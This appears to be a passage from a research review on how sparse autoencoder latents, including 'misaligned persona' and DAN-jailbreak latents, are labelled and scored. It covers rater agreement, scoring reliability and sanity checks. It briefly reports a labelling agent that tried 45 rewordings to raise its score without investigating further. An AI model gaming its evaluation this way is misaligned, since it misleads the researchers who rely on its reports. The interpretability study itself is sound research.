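Judging by the published counts, each pair of experts hand-labelled only 16, 18 or 25 of the same latents. The kappas probably come from those latents. If so, changing one decision in the group of 16 would change kappa by about 0.1. The system also directed the experts towards ambiguous latents, so agreement on ordinary ones may be higher. Persona latents are probably closer to the ambiguous ones, since many of them track a long stretch of text.

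One expert's decisions also show how a machine label can bias a human reader. This expert usually read the consensus clusters before the passages. For one latent, whose cluster was "missing", the expert looked for that idea in the passages, found few matches and rejected the explanations. The expert later noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the explanations. The same happened with two more latents. The other two experts formed their own idea from the passages first and had no such reversals.

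Arditi and Chen had Claude's descriptions available when they went through their latents, so any agreement between them and Claude on the published persona names may not be independent. Agreement is weaker evidence for a label when a person has read the machine's label first than when the two readings are separate.

Good labels can also hide a problem in the latents themselves. One expert found a latent that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except for "state", which had its own latent. Both latents had accurate explanations, but the boundary between them was arbitrary. Labellers who saw only one of the two could agree completely on its label without noticing this.

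### Agreement on narrower questions

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a rating study of persona latents. It examines how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents the assistant, four role-play personas and characters in stories. A language model first described how steering with each latent changed the answers. Two people then independently judged whether the described effect was present in each of 191 answers from 25 latents. They agreed on 93% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.85.

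That kappa is very good, but the annotators' task was much easier than assigning labels, because they had the description in front of them and only had to check an answer against it. Danilov and colleagues assigned the labels themselves in a separate step, sorting the latents into groups that included "tone", "concept" and "Assistant-inducing". The kappa does not cover that step, and they acknowledge that the boundaries between the groups are interpretive. For persona latents, the difficult part is distinguishing a tone from a speaker.

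Other high figures also come from tasks in which people check something instead of naming it. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators reached a kappa of 0.826 on whether interpretations of 40 latents were plausible. In *C²R* (2026), three people predicted where 30 latents would be active, and their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, but people can agree about where a latent is active and still label it differently.

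An early comparison of human and machine labels also doesn't measure how often labellers agree. EleutherAI concluded in 2024 that explanations by language models resemble those by humans. One member of the team labelled 35 latents, and the models labelled 350. With only one human labeller, the experiment could not measure agreement between people. It compared how well the labels predicted the latents' activity, and two labels can predict equally well even if only one mentions a character.

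Agreement also depends on who the labellers are. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which asked crowdworkers to rate how interpretable latents were, warns that a truly random sample of annotators would probably have varied more. Specialists who have read the same papers on jailbreaks and evil personas are likely to agree more often than people outside the field, partly because of that shared reading.

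### Four latents with two sets of names

A direct comparison of persona names is possible because Vetter and colleagues reused the autoencoders that Arditi and Chen had trained for *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*. A latent's index number identifies it only within one autoencoder, so the layers have to match as well. Both teams concentrated on layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Four latents appear both among Arditi and Chen's twenty and among those that Vetter and colleagues found to cause misalignment under steering:

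| Latent | Claude's description, 2025 (shortened) | Short name, 2025 | Title, 2026 | Explanation, 2026 (shortened) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 130649 | grandiose, supremacist and self-aggrandizing language, common in extremist rhetoric and propaganda | none | Propagandistic Praise | over-the-top praise and grandiose titles or claims |
| Llama 16205 | abusive relationships, manipulation and domestic violence | psychological manipulation | Abusive Control Language | gaslighting, relationship abuse and control |
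| Llama 87027 | jailbreaks and instructions to bypass safety rules or act unethically | evil persona | DAN Bypass Safety | prompts that use the "DAN" jailbreak persona and demand destructive behaviour |
| Qwen 94077 | sarcasm, with exaggerated enthusiasm or mock agreement | sarcasm | Exaggerated Sarcastic Praise | mocking commentary with exaggerated praise and an ironic tone |

The labels for Llama 16205 and Qwen 94077 are close enough to count as the same. For Llama 130649, both labels mention grandiose self-promotion and propaganda, but "supremacist" suggests hatred of some group, while "praise" could describe a poem in honour of a dictator, so the two labels would lead readers to expect different text. Testing the latent on milder passages, such as boastful advertising, could show which label is more accurate.

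Llama 87027 is the only one of the four latents that either team called a persona in its short name. Arditi and Chen named it after a character, while Vetter and colleagues named it after what a kind of prompt does. The longer texts reverse this, since Claude's description mentions no persona and the later explanation does. The teams therefore disagree about the word "persona" in both the short names and the longer descriptions.

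Going by the short names, and counting the unnamed latent as "not persona", the two teams agree on three of the four latents (75%). Chance agreement is also 75%, because one team never uses the word "persona" for these latents, so kappa is 0. Four latents are far too few to estimate anything from, but they show that 75% agreement can be no better than chance.

Whether a latent is called a persona can depend on how its title is written. For the Gemma models, Vetter and colleagues used explanations by GPT-5 and had GPT-5-mini write the titles. One Gemma 3 latent has the explanation "requests or passages that specify a persona, role, or stylistic voice to adopt", but its title, "Informal Expressive Register", doesn't mention a persona. A Qwen latent is titled "Machiavellian Strategist", which is a character, but its explanation describes an opinion, that the end justifies the means. Counting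 persona latents from the titles would therefore give a different total than counting them from the explanations.

The logit lens can't settle the four matched cases. The top tokens for Llama 87027 include "_updates", "uint" and "Libraries", and those for Llama 16205 include "Avec" and "resourceId". Neither list suggests evil or manipulation. By contrast, the top tokens of the Gemma 3 latent that the team calls "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" include "immoral", "sinister" and "sadistic". These tokens alone support at least the "harmful" part of the name.

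The two sets of names are also not fully independent. Vetter and colleagues had read Arditi and Chen's post and knew that these latents overlapped. They also do not say which of their explanations came from Neuronpedia. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia's default labels come from GPT-4o mini, and it also has labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If one of the four later explanations came from a Claude model, both names for that latent would trace back to the same family of explainers.

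The evidence behind the labels probably overlaps as well. Claude's examples included both chats and passages from the Pile, a public text collection from 2020. "DAN" prompts did not exist then, so the model that wrote the later explanation of Llama 87027 was probably given chats too, perhaps some of the same ones.

Selection matters even more, because both teams chose latents partly by their explanations. The comparison can therefore show differences in emphasis between two alarming labels, but a latent that one explainer called "cruelty" and the other "quotation marks" would probably never have become a match. Arditi and Chen's other sixteen names have no counterpart among the latents that Vetter and colleagues list as causing misalignment, so they can't show such disagreements either.

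### Why language models can agree and be wrong

Agreement between explainers is useful evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Large language models are trained on much of the same text and often receive similar prompts, so they may produce the same stock label. For example, when the passages include a jailbreak, several explainers may produce "jailbroken persona" even if the latent responds to something else in the jailbreak prompt.

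*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives two latents nearly identical labels: "Jailbroken AI personas eagerly providing harmful, dangerous content" and "Jailbroken AI personas providing harmful, dangerous instructional content". The latents are active at quite different rates, 4.9% and 11.4%. The paper describes its latents as capturing different aspects of a persona, and that may well be true, but nobody could tell these two apart by their labels. A second explainer with the same tendencies might produce the same phrases and appear to confirm them.

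Kappa adjusts for how often each rater uses a category, but it cannot detect an error that both raters make. Suppose 20 of 100 latents are most active on jailbreak prompts, but only five of them represent a character. The other 15 respond to capital letters, threats or the word "unfiltered". If two explainers label all 20 latents "personas" and no others, kappa is a perfect 1 even though 15 of the 20 labels are wrong.

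*DECODE* has some direct evidence of errors that explainers share. Of the 233 latents in its reference set, 27 (about 12%) had a pattern that was visible in the passages but absent from the explanations. In 16 of these, the explainers missed a surface pattern, such as a common part of a word, and in the other 11 they missed something about the topic, domain or tone. The set leans towards difficult cases, and the count depends on one researcher's judgement. Missed tone is especially worrying for persona latents, because a label that leaves it out can make a manner of speaking look like a subject or a character.

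Kim and colleagues recognise that labellers may agree because they share biases, and they also test each label automatically. Llama runs most of those tests and also wrote one of the three labels, so this check is only partly independent. The researchers argue that the risk is small because Llama classifies passages and doesn't rate its own work. That probably stops it from favouring its own prose, but it could still misread a passage in the same way when labelling and when testing.

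A better check would use human labellers who have not seen the machine's label, particularly if they worked from a separate sample of passages. A study of persona latents would also need many latents for tone, topic and traits, so that "persona" was neither rare nor the expected answer. The labellers should not know the steering results. They could then choose between rival names that fit the same evidence, such as "explanatory content" and "assistant persona" for GPT-4o's latent #−1. With a few hundred latents, kappa would be precise enough to show whether people can reliably tell a character from a way of speaking.

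## How labels are scored by predicting activations

Labellers can agree on a wrong label, so researchers also test labels against the latents' activations. A language model called the scorer reads the label and predicts where in a set of passages the latent is active, without seeing the activations. A better label should lead to better predictions. The test takes little enough compute to run on every latent in an autoencoder, and average scores over hundreds of latents are fairly steady. But a single latent's score can change a lot with a different set of passages, which is a problem for persona research because its claims are usually about single latents.

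### Four scores

The oldest score, simulation, comes from the 2023 work in which OpenAI labelled the neurons of GPT-2. The scorer reads the label and a passage and predicts how active the latent is on each token, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the true activations a:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})(a_i - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2 \, \sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}}$$

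A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations. Guessing gives a score of about 0, and a negative score means that the predictions tend to fall when the activations rise.

Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to predict an activation for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced detection and fuzzing, which need only yes-or-no answers. They estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with a Llama model costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. They also argue that yes-or-no answers capture most of the important information. A typical latent is inactive on nearly all text, so a label is useful mainly if it separates the few active passages from the rest.

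In detection, the scorer sees a mixture of passages and picks out those on which it expects the latent to be active. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen active passage ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half. When the scorer answers only yes or no, this simplifies to

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{h + c}{2}$$

where h is the share of active passages that the scorer accepts and c is the share of inactive passages that it rejects. A perfect scorer gets 1. One that guesses, or gives the same answer every time, gets 0.5.

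Fuzzing applies the same idea to tokens. The experimenter marks the words that activate the latent in some passages and other words in the rest. The scorer then judges whether the marked words fit the label. Random guessing again scores 0.5.

Purity measures how highly passages that express the labelled concept rank by the latent's activation. The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), and the researchers discard passages rated 1. They rank the rest by activation, highest first. For each passage that expresses the concept, they calculate the share of passages at or above its rank that express it. Purity is the average of these shares. If two of four passages express the concept and they rank first and third, purity is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.83. In a large sample, the purity expected by chance is close to the proportion of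 passages that express the concept. It is somewhat higher in a small sample.

### "Sarcastic advice" on four passages

Suppose a latent is labeled "sarcastic advice", and a scorer tests the label on four invented passages. The latent is active on the first two.

| Passage | Active word | Detection: does the passage fit? | Word marked for fuzzing | Fuzzing: does the word fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
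| Can't sleep? Try six espressos at midnight. | at | yes | at | no |
| Tell your boss everything. It always ends well. | It | yes | It | no |
| Oh good, another Monday. | none | yes | good | no |
| Drink some water and go to bed early. | none | no | some | no |

In detection, the scorer accepts both active passages and rejects one of the two inactive ones, so h is 1, c is 0.5 and the score is 0.75. The scorer wrongly accepts the remark about Monday, which is sarcastic but contains no advice.

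In fuzzing, the scorer rejects all four marked words because none of them is sarcastic on its own. h is 0 and c is 1, so the score is 0.5, the same as guessing, although neither the label nor the latent has changed. Many of Wang and colleagues' latents could cause the same problem, because their most active tokens have no obvious link to the concept.

The example also shows that the score reveals little about a persona. The scorer would probably give the same answers for "a sarcastic adviser" or "sarcasm" as for "sarcastic advice", so all three labels would get 0.75 in detection, even though the first describes a character, the second a tone and the third a kind of content. To distinguish "a sarcastic adviser" from "sarcastic advice", the test would need a passage in which a habitually sarcastic adviser says something sincere.

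### How much the scores change

The most detailed study of these scores is by van der Ben and colleagues, on the programme of the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They tested latents from two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. For each experiment they aimed for about 250 active latents and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

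- the text collection (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub)
- the random draw of passages, with five draws of ten from each latent's 100 strongest
- the explainer, Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording of the label, with three paraphrases of each

Gemini Flash did all the scoring, so the study does not show what happens when the scorer changes.

To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

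$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance measures how much scores differ between latents, and the second measures how much one latent's score changes when the procedure changes. Suppose three latents score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on one draw and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on the next. The estimated variances are 0.03 between latents and 0.02 within them, so the ICC is 0.6. The latents keep their order, but the ICC is below 1 because every score fell. An estimated ICC can be slightly negative if scores for the same latent differ more than scores for different latents. Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good.

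Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw of passages | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

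Detection scores stay reliable when a different model writes the label, and both simulation and detection scores stay reliable under paraphrase. Fuzzing has poor reliability throughout. Sensitivity to the draw of passages is the most worrying result, because the draw is pure chance. Under a new draw, simulation has an ICC of about zero, so a latent's score on one set of passages barely predicts its score on another.

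For one Pythia latent, three of the five draws produced the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while their detection scores were all 0.65. Because the label was the same, the differences in simulation score must have come from the test passages or from noise in the scoring.

The ranking of latents is just as unstable. van der Ben and colleagues compare the ten best-scoring latents from one draw with the ten best from another, dividing the number of shared latents by the number of distinct latents across both lists. With 250 latents, two random lists of ten would share 0.4 latents on average. For simulation, the overlap between draws was 0.82 times the chance level on Pythia and 0.97 times on Apertus. Detection and purity did little better, at between 1 and 2.2 times chance. Fuzzing did best,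 at 6.2 and 4.5 times chance, but that is still only about two shared latents in ten. A researcher who picked the "best explained" latents from a single draw would mostly be picking latents that scored well by chance.

Changing the explainer also changes which latents rank highest, even for detection. The overlap figures imply that the two explainers' top tens share only about one to three latents. Ties are probably part of the reason. With ten active and ten inactive passages, one changed answer moves a detection score by 0.05, and the individual scores printed in the paper do differ in steps of 0.05. Many latents must therefore have equal scores, and the choice among them is arbitrary.

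### How far to trust these figures

Some of the instability may come from the study's setup. The average simulation score over all latents ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws on Pythia, and from −0.13 to 0.46 on Apertus. Ranked by average score, the draws fall in the same order in both models, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. Something common to both runs, such as a shared random seed, may have raised or lowered all the scores together, and the ICC counts such shifts as unreliability. Such shifts can't explain all of the instability, because a shift that affects every latent equally would leave the top ten unchanged.

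The simulation test may also be noisier than OpenAI's original, which scores token by token and so uses many more data points per latent. van der Ben and colleagues describe their score as token-level, but the prompt they print calls for one number per passage. If the code works that way, each correlation uses only a few points. With ten passages, a label with no predictive value could easily get any score between about −0.6 and 0.6.

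The fuzzing result is also hard to interpret because scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, barely above chance, so there were few stable differences between latents for the ICC to detect. Paulo and colleagues got much better results with fuzzing. They asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted some 700 passages, and fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with those ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. In their comparisons of labelling methods, they scored each latent on 100 active and 100 inactive passages, with the active ones spread over its whole range of activity. The poor figures for fuzzing may therefore apply mainly to small tests.

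The low figures for different text collections are partly expected. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that a latent which scores well on the Pile and badly on Wikipedia may be specialised. A latent for villains' speech, for instance, would rarely activate on encyclopedia text. But they also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, and they consider specialisation an unlikely explanation there because they treat both as general web text. That argument is reasonable but not decisive, because the Pile also contains code and scientific papers.

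A label can also score well on one collection of text but fail on another. The explainer described one Apertus latent as headings and titles when given text from the Pile, as attributed statements when given Wikipedia, and as assembly code when given GitHub. Each label had a simulation score between 0.68 and 0.82 on its own collection. The same could happen with GPT-4o's latent #−1: "explanatory content" might score well on web pages and "assistant persona" on chats. None of the study's four collections consists of conversations with an AI assistant, which are the source of much of the evidence for persona labels.

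The study's main conclusion is that when autoencoders are compared, the four procedural choices together account for more of the variation in every score than the autoencoder's design, which contributes at most 15%. For simulation on Pythia, the draw alone accounts for 59% of the variation according to the paper's text and 50% according to its table. The exact percentages are uncertain, but either figure is far larger than the design's contribution.

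### Who writes the label and who scores it

A score may be low because the label is bad, because the scorer misapplies a good label, or because the latent responds to such a mixture of things that no short label fits. Paulo and Belrose (2026) similarly argue in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that tests of this kind make it hard to separate how interpretable a latent is from the methods used to write and score its label.

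Parkhamchuk and Payne ran into this problem in a project they described on the forum LessWrong in 2026. They began with Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source program for labelling and scoring latents, and checked its labels for 50 latents of Gemma 2 2B by hand. They judged 19 labels (38%) faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input text when the latent was about the model's next word, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

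They then built an agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, that could write its own test sentences, steer the model and revise its label. They also asked human interpretability experts to write labels with similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all three sets on the same 27 latents:

| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
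| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The post's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the experts' figure covers only detection, while the other two are averages over all three scores. Averaged the same way, the experts score 67.6%, still well below the agent's 81.6% and Delphi's 83.8%.

The examples suggest that the experts' labels scored lower because they were more careful. One latent is active on "so far", but also on "thus far" and "to date". The expert's label covered all three phrases and scored 59% in detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. For another latent, the expert wrote that it predicts a next word related to applications, which Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the correct explanation. That label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input text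 scored 85.5%.

The third score, embedding scoring, fits this reading. It only measures how similar the label and the passages are, so no language model has to follow the label's qualifications, and the expert labels scored nearly the same as the machine labels. But the measure is crude, and its correlation with human ratings was only 0.32 in Paulo and colleagues' comparison. The scorer's small size may also be part of the problem, since Paulo and colleagues found that smaller models give lower scores. A stronger model might handle a label like "active on X, but only when Y" without difficulty.

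Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the latents themselves limit the scores, because many have no clean one-sentence description. That may be true of some latents, but it does not explain why experts scored so far below Delphi on the same ones. It seems more likely that the test rewards short descriptions of typical passages and penalises information that people would want, such as exceptions and effects on the output. The agent also learned to write for the test, and in one run it tried 45 rewordings of a label to gain about 2%, without investigating the latent any further. Still, the comparison covers only 27 latents, and the claim that the experts' labels were better rests on criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne chose.

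Other teams have had more success with agents. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report that an agent that tests competing hypotheses improves on labels written in one attempt. The agent in *From Input to Output* scored 91.4% on 100 latents, against 78.3% for an earlier agent. In this test, a language model writes some prompts that should activate the latent and some near misses that should not, and the score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two kinds. For "sarcastic advice", the near misses could include sincere advice and sarcastic remarks that recommend nothing. Near misses test a label's boundaries better than random passages do. But the agent could revise its labels for up to ten rounds using feedback from the same kind of test, so part of its lead may come from practice on that test.

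In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked GPT-5-mini against human annotators. Each annotator wrote labels from the same examples the explainer had seen, then made 450 predictions about new passages. The human predictions matched the machine's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between human and machine scores was only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

The match rate and the correlation are compatible. Each latent had 15 test passages, and the average machine score was about 0.92 for most of the autoencoder designs, or roughly one mistake per latent. When scores are this close together, one or two different answers can change a latent's rank. The high match rate supports using GPT-5-mini in place of people to estimate an average over many latents, but the correlation is more relevant for comparing individual latents. Because the annotators wrote their own labels,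 the check covers labelling and scoring together and can't show how people would have scored the machine's labels.

### Scoring a handful of persona latents

van der Ben and colleagues found that the average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four text collections, even though individual latents moved up and down. A study of a whole autoencoder can tolerate this, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over hundreds of latents. Persona research can't rely on such cancelling. Wang and colleagues' argument depends heavily on latent #10, and Arditi and Chen chose ten latents per model. If the score for one of these is wrong, no average will correct it.

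Using more passages would make the scores more precise. If a scorer is right about 80% of passages in the long run, its measured score on ten active and ten inactive passages could easily be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.98. With 100 of each, the range narrows to between 0.74 and 0.86. For ten latents, this would take very little compute. Van der Ben and colleagues also recommend repeating the test on several independent draws and reporting how much the scores change.

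The passages would have to be longer too. Paulo and colleagues used passages of 32 tokens, about two sentences, as did van der Ben and colleagues. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to work badly for latents that track longer stretches of text, and leave these to future work. Many persona latents track such stretches. A 32-token excerpt from the German airmen's conversation might not show who is speaking or what they have done, so a scorer could fail on it even if the label "toxic persona" were exactly right.

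Scoring rival labels on the same passages would be even more informative. An unusually hard set of passages would lower both scores, so the comparison would depend much less on which passages were picked. For latent #10, a researcher could compare "toxic persona" with "violent or abusive content" on passages that have a toxic character or a violent or abusive subject, but not both. On a random sample of text, the two labels would lead to nearly the same predictions, so even if "toxic persona" scored very high, the researcher couldn't tell whether the latent represents a character.

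## What a high score does and does not show

A high score means that a scorer who had the label predicted the latent's activity well on one set of passages. Several researchers have tested these scores by removing something that a good score should depend on, such as the language model's training or the label itself, and the score often falls very little. Researchers can still use scores to identify labels that describe nothing and to compare explainers fairly on the same passages. But a high score is weak evidence that a latent represents a persona, because many wrong or vague labels would score just as well.

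### Latents from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models that had learned little or nothing. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model:

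| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | noise with the mean and variance of the learned weights | learned |
| Fully randomised | the same kind of noise | noise, but fixed for each token |
| Control | learned | fresh noise every time a token occurs |

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen latents and then used those labels in the fuzzing test. On the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5, which is chance level. The randomised versions did worse on the smallest models, so the overlap depends on model size.

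Heap and colleagues print two randomly drawn latents for each layer they studied in the largest model. The 16 from the trained version have an average score of 0.85, and the 16 from the version with random weights and learned embeddings average 0.87. In the last two of those layers, the average is 0.71 for the trained version and 0.94 for the random one. One random-weight latent in these layers is active on the "&" sign, and its label scores a perfect 1.000. A latent from the same layer of the trained model is active in passages about Procter & Gamble, but its label describes fragments of words, doesn't mention the company and scores 0.713.

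A random network can produce a clean latent for "&" because the sign enters as the same vector every time and the network's fixed weights transform it consistently. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already has a structure that autoencoders can pick out, and that random networks preserve or even strengthen it. Their toy experiments give some support to both possibilities but don't show which matters more.

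The control also supports the use of scoring, because it shows that the test rejects labels that describe nothing. When tokens have no consistent embedding, the explainer produces labels such as "various tokens including articles, conjunctions, prepositions", and these score about 0.5. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

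Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each latent's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that starting direction. Labels for 200 of these latents scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. This is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seems, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of the direction's squared length free to change, and the encoder, which determines when a latent is active, could learn without restriction. When the researchers froze a random encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. They describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against autoencoders.

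### Whether persona latents escape the problem

Persona latents are probably less exposed to this objection than most. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. Entropy is zero for a latent that is active only on "&" and high for one that is equally active on many different tokens. In the randomised models, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse-scoring labels. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and high-scoring labels.

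Many of the GPT-4o persona latents track long passages rather than particular words, so they probably have high entropy. If the label "toxic persona" scored well on such a latent, the score would be unlikely to come from structure that an untrained network also has. Wang and colleagues also selected their latents for their effect on the model's answers, which would not work on a network with random weights because its answers are meaningless.

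But entropy measures spread over words, and a latent for violent content could spread over as many words as a latent for villains. Passing this control would show that the latent reflects something learned, but not that it represents a character. Korznikov and colleagues also found abstract-sounding labels in their partly random autoencoders, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". The abstract content may come from the language model, which was trained, but an abstract label still does not prove that the autoencoder has isolated a unit the model uses. No published study appears to have run either control on persona latents, or with passages long enough to show who is speaking.

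### Passing the test without reading the label

The way a program builds a test can also give away the answers. Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such shortcuts in public scoring data. The clearest case is a set of fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia. Each active passage is 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the latent's strongest activation is on the middle token, so that token is nearly always marked. In the inactive passages, the marks almost always fall elsewhere, so anyone could pass by accepting every passage with a mark in the middle.

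Chen compared several such rules with the language models that had taken the same tests:

| Test data | Rule that ignores the label | Score of the rule | Score of the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 500 GPT-2 latents | accept if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, 500 GPT-2 latents | accept if the number of marks differs from the number in inactive passages | 0.969 | 0.838 |
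| Neuronpedia, 12 Gemma 2 latents | the same rule about the number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| OpenAI, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | predict activity on the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The first three rows give fuzzing scores, and the last gives correlations from the simulation test. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest passages first, so the order of the passages reveals part of the answer, but GPT-4 did not see that order when it made its predictions.

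The result for the middle token is less certain than it appears in the table. Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks in the inactive passages had been placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models' scores. The result for the rule about the number of marks doesn't depend on this inference.

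The number of marks is a particular concern for persona latents. In an active passage, the program marks only tokens with at least 30% of the peak activation. In an inactive passage, it places as many marks as the average number of tokens with any activation, however weak, in the active passages. If a latent is weakly active throughout a villain's speech and strongly active on a few words, its inactive passages would therefore have far more marks than its active ones, and the shortcut would be easier to spot.

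There is little evidence that the language models used these shortcuts. Chen found 16 passages per scorer on which the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. The three scorers mostly got these right, accepting 9, 9 and 10 of the 11 active passages and rejecting all five inactive ones. But sixteen passages are too few to settle the matter, and a scorer's accuracy on a latent rose somewhat with the accuracy of the mark-counting rule. The random-transformer experiment offers some indirect reassurance. Heap and colleagues based their tests on Delphi, and Chen found similar flaws in its current version. If their scorer had relied on the marks, the meaningless labels in the control should have scored above 0.5.

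Chen also tested whether removing the shortcut changes the results. Chen ran the simulation test on a commercial model called Jev for 49 latents, first with Neuronpedia's passages and then with passages cut from web text at random positions. Jev's average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, though the passages also differed in length and composition. The ranking of the latents was fairly similar on both sets (rank correlation 0.73). When Chen swapped the labels between latents, the score on the new passages dropped to 0.013, so the real labels contained a lot of information.

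These results support using scores to compare explainers under fixed conditions, though Chen warns that the experiment could have missed a partial change in the ranking. They don't support drawing strong conclusions from a score's absolute size. For example, a fuzzing score of 0.84 is lower than the 0.97 that a rule with no access to the label gets. Chen proposes reporting the best such rule's result beside every score, which would take very little extra work.

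### One description for several latents

A label that fairly passes every test may still fit many other latents equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand for *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The experts used only 235 different labels. 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns".

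McCann measures how much uncertainty remains about which latent is meant once a reader knows the label:

$$H(F \mid A) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

N is the number of latents, and n_a is the number with label a. The result for the 722 latents is 2.85 bits, about the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely latents.

The exact figures probably don't carry over to other collections. Most of the most common labels in this one concern singular and plural forms, so the latents come from a narrow range of concepts. McCann also pools latents from two language models and many layers. More than half of the repeated labels occur in at least two layers, and a reader who knew the layer could tell some of those latents apart. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap even more, but did not test any.

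The ten GPT-4o latents show the same problem on a small scale. Wang and colleagues use "sarcastic persona" for #89, #31 and #55 together, so a reader who learns that "a sarcastic persona latent" rose after fine-tuning can't tell which of the three it was. The individual names are all different, so McCann's formula would show no overlap among them. But "sarcasm/satire", the name of #31, would also suit most of the passages for #55, and the descriptions of #89 ("bad-advice satire") and #340 ("sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense") are nearly interchangeable. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the autoencoder's other latents also respond to sarcasm.

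An ordinary detection score can't show whether a label applies to only one latent. Two latents with the same label must get the same score if they are active on the same test passages. The label "sarcasm" could also score 0.9 on each of several latents that are active on partly different text. Two research groups could then both report a "sarcasm latent" but be referring to different latents. Giving the index number and the autoencoder makes clear which latent is meant, though it doesn't make the label more precise.

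McCann proposes a discrimination score, which tests the label itself by comparing its latent with others that are active on similar text. For #31 and #55, a researcher would collect pairs of passages, one on which only #31 is active and one on which only #55 is. The scorer reads the label of #31 and judges which passage fits it better. With the plain label "sarcasm", the scorer should be right about half the time, because both passages are sarcastic. With "requests for satire", it should do much better if that is what sets #31 apart. For eight similar latents and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that the method would take about 32 times as much work as a single detection test, which is feasible for ten persona latents. McCann has not yet tried it.

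Dividing each detection score by the number of latents with the same label would take less work but seems less useful. The result depends on how many latents somebody happened to label, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by changing one word in the label.

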